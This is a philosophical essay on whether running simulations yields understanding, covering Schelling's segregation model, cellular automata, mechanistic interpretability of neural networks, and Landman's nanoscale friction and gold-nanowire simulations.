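Suppose a penny has six neighbours and two are pennies. That is exactly a third, so it stays. If one of those two leaves, only one of its five remaining neighbours is a penny, so it moves too. Arrivals also cause moves. A dime with two dimes among its five neighbours stays if one penny arrives next to it, because two in six is still a third, but a second penny makes it two in seven and the dime leaves. Coins leave squares where their own kind is scarce and settle where it is less scarce, so the moves tend to separate the two kinds. The board usually ends up with large blocks of each, although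 every coin would have stayed in place with two unlike neighbours for every like one.

Everyone can be content on a mixed board. If the coins alternate like the colours of a chessboard, half the neighbours of a coin in the middle are of its own kind, as are two out of five at an edge and one out of three in a corner, so no coin moves. Mild preferences therefore don't make segregation inevitable, but a random starting board is very unlikely to lead to such an arrangement.

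Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of agent-based models, turned this way of working into a general requirement in 1999: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence". On this view, we haven't explained a social pattern until we have produced it from rules for individuals, but producing it may not be enough. Epstein called a set of rules that produces the pattern a "candidate explanation", which leaves open whether it is the right one.

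Epstein and several colleagues went further and simulated the Ancestral Puebloans, often called the Anasazi, who lived in Long House Valley in Arizona from about 800 to 1300. They used evidence about soil and climate to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year. The simulated households farmed, had children, and moved when their harvests were too small. A first version produced far too many people. A version published in 2002 let households differ, for example in when they had children and when they died, and it matched the archaeological record much more closely. But some simulated households stayed in the valley after 1300, when the real population had left. The modellers suggested that additional "push and pull" factors had led the last people to leave, but still held that their model explained much of the history.

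The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, in *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, argues that the Anasazi simulation doesn't explain what happened, and contrasts it with a simulated car crash. Engineers can explain why a windscreen broke because they have measured the car's materials and their program uses well-confirmed laws of motion. The Anasazi modellers had no comparable evidence for their rules of household behaviour. Nobody can observe these households, and studies of other farming societies may not apply to them, since attitudes to sharing and cooperation vary widely. The simulation's good fit is weak evidence for the rules, because many other rules would fit about as well. The modellers themselves got similar results by simulating individuals of different ages instead of households.

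Networks A and B posed the same problem on a smaller scale.

Grüne-Yanoff thinks it doesn't help much to call the simulation a candidate explanation. Two or three candidates would bring us closer to an answer, because we could look for evidence to choose between them, but with thousands, nearly all the work of finding the explanation remains. He allows that simulations can offer something more modest, a possible account of how the abilities of the parts add up to an ability of the whole. For example, a population can disperse in a drought because its households can move, whatever made the real households leave. He doesn't think the Anasazi models achieved even this, because they left out the factor that emptied the valley.

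Not all of this applies to Schelling, whose model doesn't have to match a particular history. Many people would infer strong prejudice from a segregated city, and one possible case in which mild preferences produce segregation is enough to show that this inference is unsafe. Grüne-Yanoff's demand for evidence about the rules is reasonable when the question is why Chicago is segregated.

A simulation can also produce a pattern for reasons that have nothing to do with the world. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010), in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, describe two simulations that Huberman and Glance published in 1993. The cells in a square grid played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Each simulation began with one defector surrounded by cooperators. When all the cells updated at the same moment, cooperation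 was still widespread after 200 rounds. When they updated one at a time, which is more realistic, it had disappeared after about 100. Someone who ran only the first version could easily have attributed the cooperation to the players' strategies, when it depended on the program's timing.

### Thought experiments that nobody can follow

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000) compare simulations to thought experiments in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*. In an ordinary thought experiment, such as Galileo's about the two falling objects, the listener can follow each step from the assumptions to the conclusion. In a simulation the conclusion also follows from the assumptions, but not in an obvious way. They therefore hold that a simulation's results themselves need explaining. The researcher has to form hypotheses about why the program behaves as it does and test them with further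 runs before she can use it to think about the world.

Someone who runs Schelling's model with coins on a board is surprised to see the coins form blocks. She can explain the blocks once she realizes that each coin's departure makes others of the same kind more likely to leave, and she can then answer questions about boards she hasn't tried. She might never have thought of this explanation without running the model, but she still has to work it out herself.

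In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss doubt that simulation calls for new philosophy, arguing that the problems people raise about it are mostly old problems about models and experiments. A scientist who studies a simulated atmosphere to learn about the real one is in much the same position as one who studies mice to learn about people. Frigg and Reiss give the example of a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. We can solve the equation of motion exactly when the hinge is locked, but we need a computer when it is free. The symbols in the equation still stand for the same angles and positions, and finding an exact solution would not change how the model relates to the world.

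They seem right about that, but a person can learn different things from the two pendulums. An exact solution often lets her see how the motion depends on the length of the arm, while a simulation gives her one case at a time. Frigg and Reiss themselves note that numerical results are less revealing in this way. They also say that a moving picture contains the same information as an ordered list of numbers, so our preference for the picture is a matter of psychology. This is a good reply to someone who thinks pictures make a simulation more trustworthy, but it matters less for human understanding, which depends partly on psychology. If a person can answer more what-if questions after seeing the picture than after reading the list, she understands more by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard.

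Frigg and Reiss do accept that simulation brings one new difficulty. If a model we can solve exactly gives a wrong result and the algebra is correct, its assumptions must be wrong. When a simulation gives a wrong result, the fault may lie in its assumptions or in the computer's approximations. Even a correct result may come from two errors that cancel out. In a reply summarised by Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich, the philosopher Paul Humphreys thinks simulation is new in other ways too, including its epistemic opacity, which means that a person cannot follow or check the relevant steps of the process.

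Economists largely avoid simulation because they believe that one comes to understand a model by solving it, according to work by Lehtinen and Kuorikoski that the same review cites. Rule 90 gives this view some support, since counting routes shows why the row is nearly empty at step 1,024, which a printout of all 1,024 steps would not.

### Simple truths about irreducible systems

Rule 110 obeys some simple laws that we can prove without running it, even if there is no shortcut to the exact details of its behavior. So the lack of such a shortcut does not imply that running a system is all the understanding there can be.

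In any starting row with a finite number of live cells, the live cell furthest to the right has a dead neighbour on its right, so it never dies. Every cell beyond it is dead and has a dead right-hand neighbour, so none ever becomes live. The dead cell just left of the pattern has a live right-hand neighbour, so it becomes live at the next step. The pattern therefore grows by exactly one cell per step to the left and never to the right. Starting from one live cell, it will be 1,000,001 cells wide after a million steps, with a live cell at each end, but finding out which cells between them are live may require running all million steps.

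Other laws come from observation. Bedau describes two variants of the Game of Life. In 3-3 Life, a cell is live at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are live now, and random starting patterns quickly shrink to a few small pieces that stay still or flicker. In 2-2 Life the number is two, and nearly every pattern spreads without end in a disordered mass. After a little experimenting, anyone can predict whether a pattern will shrink or spread, but only a simulation will give the exact arrangement of cells.

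A person who has learned these two laws by watching can answer many what-if questions. She knows, for instance, that changing a few starting cells in 2-2 Life will almost certainly not stop the spread. But she may not know why the law holds, and an untried starting pattern might break it. The proof about Rule 110 shows why its conclusion is true, and no untried pattern could overturn it.

Large-scale facts can also explain particular events. Bedau imagines a transit strike that puts so many extra cars on the road that traffic jams and everyone in an office is late. A list of which car blocked which would leave out the important fact that other cars would have caused the same jam, because the density of traffic had passed a critical level. Someone who knows this understands the delay better than someone who has only the list, and can say what would have prevented it.

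Not every event has an explanation of this kind. Bedau contrasts two sources of six evenly spaced gliders in the Game of Life. One is a glider gun, a pattern that sends out gliders at regular intervals. Knowing that it is a gun explains the stream and lets us predict that more gliders will follow. The other is a disorderly mass of cells that contains no gun but happens to send out six gliders. The argument for running the system is strongest in this second case, because there is nothing to know about the stream beyond the histories of the individual cells. Even so, someone with a complete record of those histories would have to run the pattern again to find out what moving one cell would do.

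## What would count as explaining a trained network

The designer of a cellular automaton writes its rule before running it, whereas the designers of a neural network write only the procedure that produces the network. Understanding "the network" can therefore mean understanding the training procedure, the trained network with its final weights, or the part of the world that the training examples came from, such as skin cancer or the weather. A person can understand one of these well and another badly.

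### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do in an ordinary course. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how the network uses them to distinguish cats from dogs, even though anyone can inspect them all.

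Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable list for the board game Go, where any small set of rules leaves out a lot that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and a network with the same knowledge has to store it somewhere. In 2019, networks that classify everyday photographs could not readily be compressed to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't interpret the compressed versions.

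For Lillicrap and Kording, a useful description of a trained network would let programmers write such a network directly, without training it. They leave open whether anyone will ever have one. But this asks for more than understanding usually requires. A person can understand how a dictionary works without being able to write out its definitions from memory. In the same way, a network may hold a vast number of facts but store and combine them by a method that is short to describe. The balloon argument shows that we can't expect a short copy of the network, which is different from a short explanation of how it works. (Freeborn's definition is easier to satisfy, since it only asks for a model more compact than the full data.)

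However, knowing the training procedure is no substitute for knowing the trained network. The same procedure can produce network A or network B, so someone who knows only the procedure can't say what removing h2 would do.

### Learning about the world from an unreadable network

Many scientists who use neural networks want to understand a disease or a climate pattern, not the network itself. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can often succeed even if nobody knows how the network works.

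Sullivan starts with Schelling's model of segregation. We learn the same thing from the model whether someone runs it with coins or in any programming language. Likewise, a climate scientist doesn't need to know which of two standard methods her program uses to compute factorials. Sullivan concludes that ignorance of a model's inner details need not prevent understanding, unless we know only its inputs and outputs. The main obstacle is "link uncertainty", her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For example, to explain why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that mild preferences affect where people move. They found limited evidence of this about twenty years after Schelling published his model.

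Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

One network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Sullivan thinks the network can therefore help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

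Researchers at Mount Sinai trained a neural network called Deep Patient on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted which of 78 conditions patients would develop, and raised accuracy by 15%. But it did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence that a patient will develop the disease. If so, the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan holds that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict disease from records and suggests hypotheses to investigate, but doesn't yet explain why people fall ill.

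The remaining network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it told them apart 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones, and other research counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that the network does not help us understand why orientations differ.

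The three networks give different amounts of understanding although they are equally opaque, so Sullivan attributes the difference to link uncertainty. This shows that link uncertainty matters, but it doesn't rule out that opacity matters too. Making the networks less opaque might still increase the understanding that all three give, just as glasses would help three equally short-sighted people reading in different light.

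Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are less willing to rely on opaque models. They compare such a model to an oracle whose prophecies we could believe only because earlier ones had come true. Citing the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, they say that using a network to explain nature seems untenable unless we know the reasons behind its predictions. This is a serious worry for the mole network, because we know from dermatology that a mole's appearance matters, but not which aspects of it the network responds to. If doctors had tended to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, the network might have learned to respond to rulers.

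Sullivan partly anticipates this. She mentions a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and says that researchers need enough general knowledge of a network to catch such mistakes. But then finding evidence for the link requires some understanding of the network, so opacity and link uncertainty are less separate than her comparison suggests.

### Better predictions, less understanding

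A network's opacity matters most when scientists want to know something hidden inside it. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) describes two cases in which researchers wanted to know what certain brain cells compute.

Some devices read a person's intended movements from the motor cortex and use them to steer a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The program draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, makes it longer the more the neuron fires, and adds up the arrows. If a "down" neuron fires three times as strongly as a "left" neuron, the arm moves about 18 degrees to the left of straight down. The method also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, which is false. Researchers later trained a recurrent network,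 one with feedback loops, to do the same job. It lets users reach targets faster and more accurately than the 1986 method does, but even its builders can't describe how a neuron's firing relates to the intended speed and direction.

Early models of cells in the visual system added the light in some parts of a cell's field of view and subtracted the light in others. They predicted responses to dots and bars quite well but failed on natural images. A network trained on the responses of retinal cells to flickering noise predicted responses to films of real scenes fairly well.

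Chirimuuta concludes that in this kind of research, predictive accuracy trades off against understanding. The older models are intelligible because they are close to linear, rest on stated assumptions, have readable formulas, and suggest a wiring diagram. She expects the trade-off to last even if researchers learn to extract a network's formula, because it would have too many terms, combined in ways too complicated for anyone to see what changing one of them would do. She doesn't claim that the trade-off holds throughout science, but expects it where a system is too complicated for simple formulas and scientists need predictions outside controlled conditions.

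These cases count against relying on link uncertainty alone. The networks predict real cells well under new conditions, so the link is strong in one important respect, but the researchers haven't learned what the cells compute. Sullivan could reply that she accepts that inner details matter when the question is about them.

It is less clear that the older models give more understanding. They are false, and Chirimuuta accepts that understanding therefore doesn't require true explanations. Strevens would accept that only if the false parts make no difference to what is being explained, and they clearly do make a difference for natural images. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, the older models give some understanding of how the cells respond to dots and bars, but much less of how they respond to anything else.

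Even when a network is complicated, there may be something simple to find. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* mentions a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned from simulated orbits to predict the movements of planets but failed to uncover the governing laws, which fit on one line. Chirimuuta's prediction that the trade-off will last concerns the complete formula. There may still be simple truths about a system whose full behaviour is complicated, as with Rule 110.

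### Four requirements

Any network's output can be explained completely by listing every multiplication and addition that led to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and note that it amounts to a proof that the input gives that output. But it is rarely illuminating. They want a shorter explanation, expressed in terms of what the network has learned, and set four requirements for it.

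- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself. A language model only turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. A chatbot is a larger system, with a program that picks the words and perhaps tools such as web search. Someone who explains an answer by reading the reasoning that the chatbot wrote out is explaining the system.
- **Ontic.** The explanation refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives causes in order, but there is no aether.
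- **Causal-mechanistic.** The explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod got longer because metals expand when heated" only cites a law. A causal-mechanistic explanation would say that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them and so lengthens the rod.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible result would show that the explanation is wrong. "This unit does something useful" would survive almost any experiment.

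An explanation can meet all four requirements and still be incorrect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a measure of success called explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's at each layer. Suppose someone offers B's method as an explanation of A. It gives the right output for all four ordinary inputs, but for (1, 1) it gives 0 for both hidden units, while in A they are 2 and 1.

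The table applies the four requirements to heat maps, labelled neurons and traced circuits, all of which researchers commonly produce. A heat map colours the parts of an input that mattered most to the output. A labelled neuron is a unit with a description of what it detects. A traced circuit is a set of connected units with an account of what each contributes.

| | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
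|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Yes | Partly; it shows real effects of the input but no inner parts | No | Yes, by covering the coloured parts |
| Labelled neuron | Yes | Only if the unit really represents what the label says | No, it covers a single step | Yes, if the label is precise enough to predict new cases |
| Traced circuit | Yes | Only if its units represent what the account says | Yes, if it leaves no gaps | Yes, by changing its parts |

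A simple way to make a heat map is to set each input to 0 in turn and record how much the output changes. For (1, 1), each input gets a score of 1 in network A, because setting either to 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. Networks A and B have identical heat maps for all four ordinary input pairs, because setting an input to 0 always gives one of those four pairs, where A and B agree. A map like this therefore can't show whether a network adds or compares its inputs, though it can reveal that a wolf detector relies on snow.

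Someone who watched A's h2 on the four ordinary inputs would probably label it "both inputs are 1". That label is wrong for (2, 0), where h2 is also 1, so "the total is above 1" is a better label. To decide whether a unit represents a property, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and inserting the activation must make the network behave as if the property were present. With the better label, h2 meets all three. It is positive exactly when the total is above 1, and removing it makes the output for (1, 1) wrong. If we force it to 1 when the input is (1, 0), the output falls from 1 to −1, because the network subtracts as if the total were above 1.

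The full account of A's circuit, in which h1 is the total and h2 is the excess over 1, meets every requirement. Explanations of circuits from large networks are often less satisfactory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some published explanations match the network poorly at certain layers, and that the network performs noticeably worse when researchers replace the part described with the explanation.

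None of the four requirements is that a person must be able to follow the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this separately with a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. The weak version is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these, given good explanations and enough time. This version would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the conjecture is true, and say that the field can't succeed if even the weak version is false.

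Explaining a model may also not be enough to explain the system it belongs to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that when many AI agents interact, the group will behave in ways that studying each agent doesn't reveal, as happens in a market.

### One correct description or several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network that generalizes beyond its training examples contains one ideal explanation, which researchers try to extract. They support this with an argument from philosophy of science: if a theory keeps predicting new results correctly, its success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly true. They argue that, likewise, an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer probably describes what the network does.

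Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Their example is sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into components that are easier to interpret. If researchers ask for more components, one component often splits into several more specific ones. Many see this as a problem because they assume there is one true list of components. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the only correct one. They recommend choosing a description to suit a purpose, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception.

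This seems right about levels of detail. The formulas for A and the phrase "adds its inputs, then cancels the excess" are both correct, and they are useful for different things. But "A compares its inputs" is wrong at any level of detail, so we still have to choose between rival explanations even if we accept several levels. The argument from miracles is weakest where rivals fit equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found they did for small XOR networks.

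Williams and colleagues also warn that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a pattern of activation, and for what it represents, such as a curve in a picture. Two researchers may therefore seem to disagree about a network's features when one is asking what the network represents and the other is asking where in the network it is represented.

They also argue that studying behaviour helps researchers find mechanisms, especially if they look for patterns of failure and for unusual cases, like the input (2, 0) that separates A from B.

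### Explaining how mechanisms form

Even a perfect circuit description wouldn't explain why training produced that mechanism instead of another. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare this to biology, where people understand organisms better once they know how evolution produced them. They argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging and propose calling it "learning mechanics". Like the physics of gases, it would predict averages and overall quantities instead of every weight.

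Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence. Mathematicians can solve some simple cases exactly, such as networks whose units only compute weighted sums. Other cases become simpler when researchers assume that each layer has infinitely many units. A network's error often falls in a regular way as developers increase its size and the amount of data. Theory also helps developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. If they scale a network as the theory prescribes, they can find the best learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Finally, networks with different designs and training data often come to represent things in similar ways, although Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this finding depends on how researchers measure similarity.

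Such a theory could help people who look for mechanisms. They often assume, for instance, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations and matters for only a small share of inputs. Simon and colleagues want to work out from the training process when these assumptions hold.

One objection is that people have looked for a theory of this kind for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers now have far more to measure in modern networks, and that many more people are working on the problem. Another objection is that AI will understand itself before we do. Simon and colleagues answer that people need a theory they can follow themselves to oversee AI systems without relying on those same systems.

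Lillicrap and Kording also recommended studying how systems learn, but they were wary of comparing brains with gases. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique. They doubted that anyone could find a compact description that could do what a brain does. Simon and colleagues have a different aim, and they accept that their theory will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. It could predict a network's overall error without explaining how the network recognises a cat.

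With a theory of training for XOR, we might be able to predict what share of random starting weights lead to networks like A. An investigator with one trained network would still have to examine it to find out which kind it was, but she would know what to look for.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers usually examine a large network by searching for a circuit. They choose a task, decide how much error to accept, and look for the smallest set of connections that can do the task on its own. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, as with combinations of ablations.

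In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham used computational complexity theory to study whether there is a faster way to find the smallest circuit in a network. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites their work for the conclusion that this search is intractable. This means that, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong, no method can find the smallest circuit in every network in time that grows only moderately with the network's size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found that many variants of the problem are also hard, some even when an approximate answer would do, but that some more modest questions are tractable.

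These are worst-case results, which concern methods that must work for every possible network. Because of them, we shouldn't expect a tool that always finds the smallest circuit quickly, even with faster computers or an AI system doing the search.

But the networks that make finding circuits hard in the worst case may be very unlike those that training produces. If training tends to create regular structures, as Simon and colleagues hope, finding circuits in trained networks may be much easier, though we can't tell from the worst-case results whether it is.

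Researchers also don't need the smallest circuit. They can start with the whole network and remove unneeded parts one at a time until removing any single remaining part would spoil the result. For 1,000 parts, this takes at most 500,500 tests, compared with about 10^301 possible sets of parts. The resulting circuit may not be the smallest, but each part is needed as long as the others stay in place. This assumes a fixed list of test inputs, because checking every possible input can itself be very hard. For more certainty, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers an automated search for circuits with provable guarantees.

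*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* notes that the circuit a researcher finds may depend heavily on how she measures performance and how much error she allows. This is a problem even in small networks such as A. Removing h2 from A causes an error of 2 on (1, 1) and none on the other three ordinary inputs, so the average error is 0.5. If she allows an average error of 0.5, the smallest circuit leaves out h2, the part that explains why A gives 0 on (1, 1). If she allows an error of at most 0.5 on each input, the circuit must include h2.

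A circuit that is hard to find may still be easy to understand once found, just as the factors of a large number are easy to check even if they took years to find. Conversely, a program might quickly find a circuit with ten thousand connections that does the task perfectly, but the investigator might be no better able to say how it works.

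## Case histories from nanoscience and climate science

Physicists and climate scientists have worked for decades with programs whose steps nobody can follow one by one. They write the equations themselves, unlike the makers of a trained network, but the results still surprise them. What they have learned, and how they learned it, is useful evidence on whether running a system leads to understanding it.

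### Gold atoms that jump

In 1990 the physicist Uzi Landman of Georgia Tech and three colleagues published simulations of a fine nickel tip touching a flat gold surface. Their method, molecular dynamics, treats each atom as a particle. The program calculates the force on each atom from the atoms around it, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats the process. The forces came from well-known physics, and the program included nothing about wires.

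When the tip came within about 4 ångströms of the surface, gold atoms jumped about 2 ångströms towards it in roughly a trillionth of a second. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a gold atom is nearly 3 ångströms across.) When the researchers pulled the tip away, the gold stretched into a wire about a nanometre thick. Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, quotes Landman as saying that this amazed the group "because gold is not supposed to do this". Some years later, experimenters confirmed the prediction with an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a sharp tip.

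By 1996 the group could explain much about the jump. Landman, Luedtke and Gao, in *Atomic-Scale Issues in Tribology*, trace it to a difference in surface energy. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours to bond with than atoms inside, so creating a surface takes energy, and a nickel surface takes more than a gold one. Gold therefore lowers the total energy when it spreads over nickel. The group also simulated a gold tip above a nickel surface, and the gold atoms jumped there too.

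The wire lengthens in stages. As the tip rises, the layers of atoms near the narrowest part of the wire stretch but stay in order, and the stress builds up to about 3 gigapascals, about ten times what ordinary gold can bear. Then the atoms briefly become disordered and rearrange themselves with one more layer than before. This relieves the stress and leaves the wire thinner at its narrowest part and about 2 ångströms longer. The force on the tip rises as the layers stretch and falls as they rearrange.

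### Shaking a lubricant

Landman's group also studied lubricants between surfaces only a few molecules apart. The molecules form layers and resist sliding, so the lubricant behaves more like a soft solid than an oil.

In *Friction Control in Thin-Film Lubrication* (1998), Gao, Luedtke and Landman simulated a film four layers thick, with about 150 molecules in each layer, between two solid blocks. A spring pulled the upper block sideways. At 1 metre per second the block stuck, slipped and stuck again. At 20 metres per second it slid almost steadily, with much less friction. The researchers wanted the low friction without the high speed.

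In earlier simulations, narrowing the gap by only about 1 ångström had suddenly driven out about a layer's worth of molecules. Since such a small vertical movement could disturb the film so much, they added a vertical oscillation of 1.5 ångströms to the upper block as it slid at 1 metre per second. When the oscillation was fast enough, the sticking stopped and friction fell to a very low level.

How fast the oscillation must be depends on how long the molecules take to flow back into the gap and settle. To estimate this, the researchers cut the spring during a low-friction run and timed the molecules' return, which took about 300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). They then divided that time by the oscillation period.

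| Period of oscillation | 300 picoseconds ÷ period | What the block did |
|---|---|---|
| 40 picoseconds | 7.5 | Slid smoothly with very low friction |
| 400 picoseconds | 0.75 | Stuck and slipped, but irregularly |
| 2,000 picoseconds | 0.15 | Alternated between sticking and short spells of easy sliding |

At the shortest period, the block disturbs the molecules again long before they can settle, while the longest period leaves them plenty of time to form layers between disturbances.

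This ratio helps predict what would happen in cases nobody has run. Suppose another lubricant takes ten times as long to settle. A period of 400 picoseconds, which was too slow for the first lubricant, would give a ratio of 7.5, so the friction should be very low. Gao and colleagues say that lubricants with more complex molecules need less frequent shaking, though they cite only unpublished results for this. They also warn that other processes may matter when the ratio is small.

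Finally, they wrote a far simpler model in which a single number describes how ordered the lubricant is. They set most of its parameters from the runs without oscillation. When they added the oscillation, the simple model came close to the full simulation at all three periods.

### Control without insight

Lenhard uses Landman's work to argue for a new kind of understanding, which he calls pragmatic. Scientists know the laws that govern atoms, but the equations for a system with many atoms are too hard to solve, so nobody can work out the system's behaviour from the laws by reasoning alone. Lenhard calls this the complexity barrier. A researcher can get round it by running a simulation many times, changing the settings and looking at the pictures, until she has a feel for how the model behaves. She can then control the phenomenon, for instance by finding the conditions that reduce friction,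 even though the model remains opaque to her. The test of pragmatic understanding is whether she can build things that work.

Lenhard says this reverses Feynman's idea. Feynman, following Dirac, wanted to know roughly what an equation would imply without solving it. Lenhard's researcher has a similar foresight, but she gets it from an enormous number of calculations done by a machine.

His other main example is density functional theory, a method for working out the properties of molecules. Following every electron in a large molecule takes too much computation, so the method replaces the electrons with their average density. In most cases nobody can determine one part of the resulting equation exactly, so chemists adjust it until their numerical experiments come out right, and then use it to predict other cases. Walter Kohn, who developed the theory, shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry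 with John Pople, who wrote programs that made such calculations practical. A 2002 workshop report for the US Department of Energy presented the method as a model of the "quantitative understanding" that nanotechnology needed.

Lenhard is clearly right that people can control a system through a program they can't follow, but it is less clear that Landman's group did so without insight. In Lenhard's account, which describes a later simulation with long-chain molecules, the researchers met high friction, changed how the surfaces moved, and found that the friction fell. But the 1998 paper gives a reason for trying the oscillation, a mechanism, and a ratio for predicting when it will work. The 1996 paper likewise explains the jump and the growth of the wire. Lenhard correctly points out that the relation between the wire and the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, remains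 opaque, but an explanation doesn't have to begin with the most basic equation. "The block shakes the molecules before they can settle" explains the low friction quite well, and it is a valuable explanation by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard because it lets us answer so many what-if questions.

These two cases are better evidence that people can work out explanations with the help of an opaque program than that they can do without explanations. Density functional theory supports Lenhard's argument better, because chemists rely on adjustments that they justify mainly by how well those adjustments work.

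A single successful case refutes the claim that nobody ever learns anything from an opaque simulation, but it cannot show how often people succeed. Philosophers pick famous cases, and a simulation that gave somebody a confident but mistaken feel for a system is unlikely to become famous. Nobody tested Landman's understanding, either. The papers record what the group had worked out by the time of publication, but not how well any of its members could have predicted a new run.

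Lenhard accepts that explanations based on theory are better than pragmatic understanding, but says they may be out of reach in much of nanoscience. He compares the situation to medical research on animals, where researchers learn what a treatment does to a mouse although much about the mouse remains opaque to them. But doctors go on to test the treatment on people, and nanoscientists may have no such step, since Landman suggested that simulation is often the only way to look at the nanoscale.

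### When familiarity feels like understanding

Someone with a feeling for a model may have a real ability or only a sense of understanding. Kuorikoski (2009) argues in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* that discussions of simulation often confuse the two, and wants explicit criteria to replace appeals to that sense. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski call the illusion of understanding an ever-present danger in modelling, and Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that scientists are prone to it.

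A simulation could produce the illusion of understanding. Someone who has watched the gold wire form fifty times expects it to form and can describe every stage. The animation is smooth and vivid, and nothing in it looks strange to her any more. But she can't predict from this what would happen with a silver surface.

The remedy is for her to write down answers to a list of what-if questions about the lubricant before the next run, such as what happens if the molecules settle ten times more slowly or the blocks are twice as wide. She then runs the program and counts how many she got right. If she knows only that shaking helped, she might guess that the old shaking period will work in both cases, or she might have no idea. Knowing about the settling time, she can reason that molecules take longer to get in and out of a wider gap, so slower shaking should be enough, which is also the answer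 Gao and colleagues give.

Lenhard could accept this test, because he too judges understanding by what a person can do. The disagreement is partly about how much ability understanding requires. For him, reliable rules for building devices are enough, but the list of questions can always get longer, and some of the later ones are about why the rules work. An engineer who needs a low-friction bearing may never have to answer those, but she will if she changes the lubricant and the bearing seizes.

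Kuorikoski also wants philosophers to rethink the individual mind's role in a scientific community's understanding. This matters in simulation, where one person may have written the force calculations and another may have chosen the settings. A group can pass the test even if no member would pass alone, which is good for the science but doesn't show what any one investigator understands.

### What exactly is opaque

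Humphreys, who introduced the term "epistemic opacity", thinks simulation can reduce people's understanding. In a passage from his 2004 book that Lenhard quotes, he says we understand the results of most traditional models because we can break the path from input to output into steps and accept each step, both on its own and in combination with the others. A student can do this with a page of algebra but not with a simulation that performs a billion operations a second.

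*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. A proof that a mathematician has not read is opaque to her in the first sense, but she can change that by reading it. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, since no human could examine and justify every element of them.

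Lenhard replies that simulation programs are highly modular, so one can take them apart. But he adds that scientists don't accept the parts one at a time; they adjust several parameters together until, say, the tip and the gold behave reasonably, and then accept the whole program. This is a weak defence of understanding, because errors in the parts may cancel out, and replacing a single part may then produce a wrong answer where the program had always been right.

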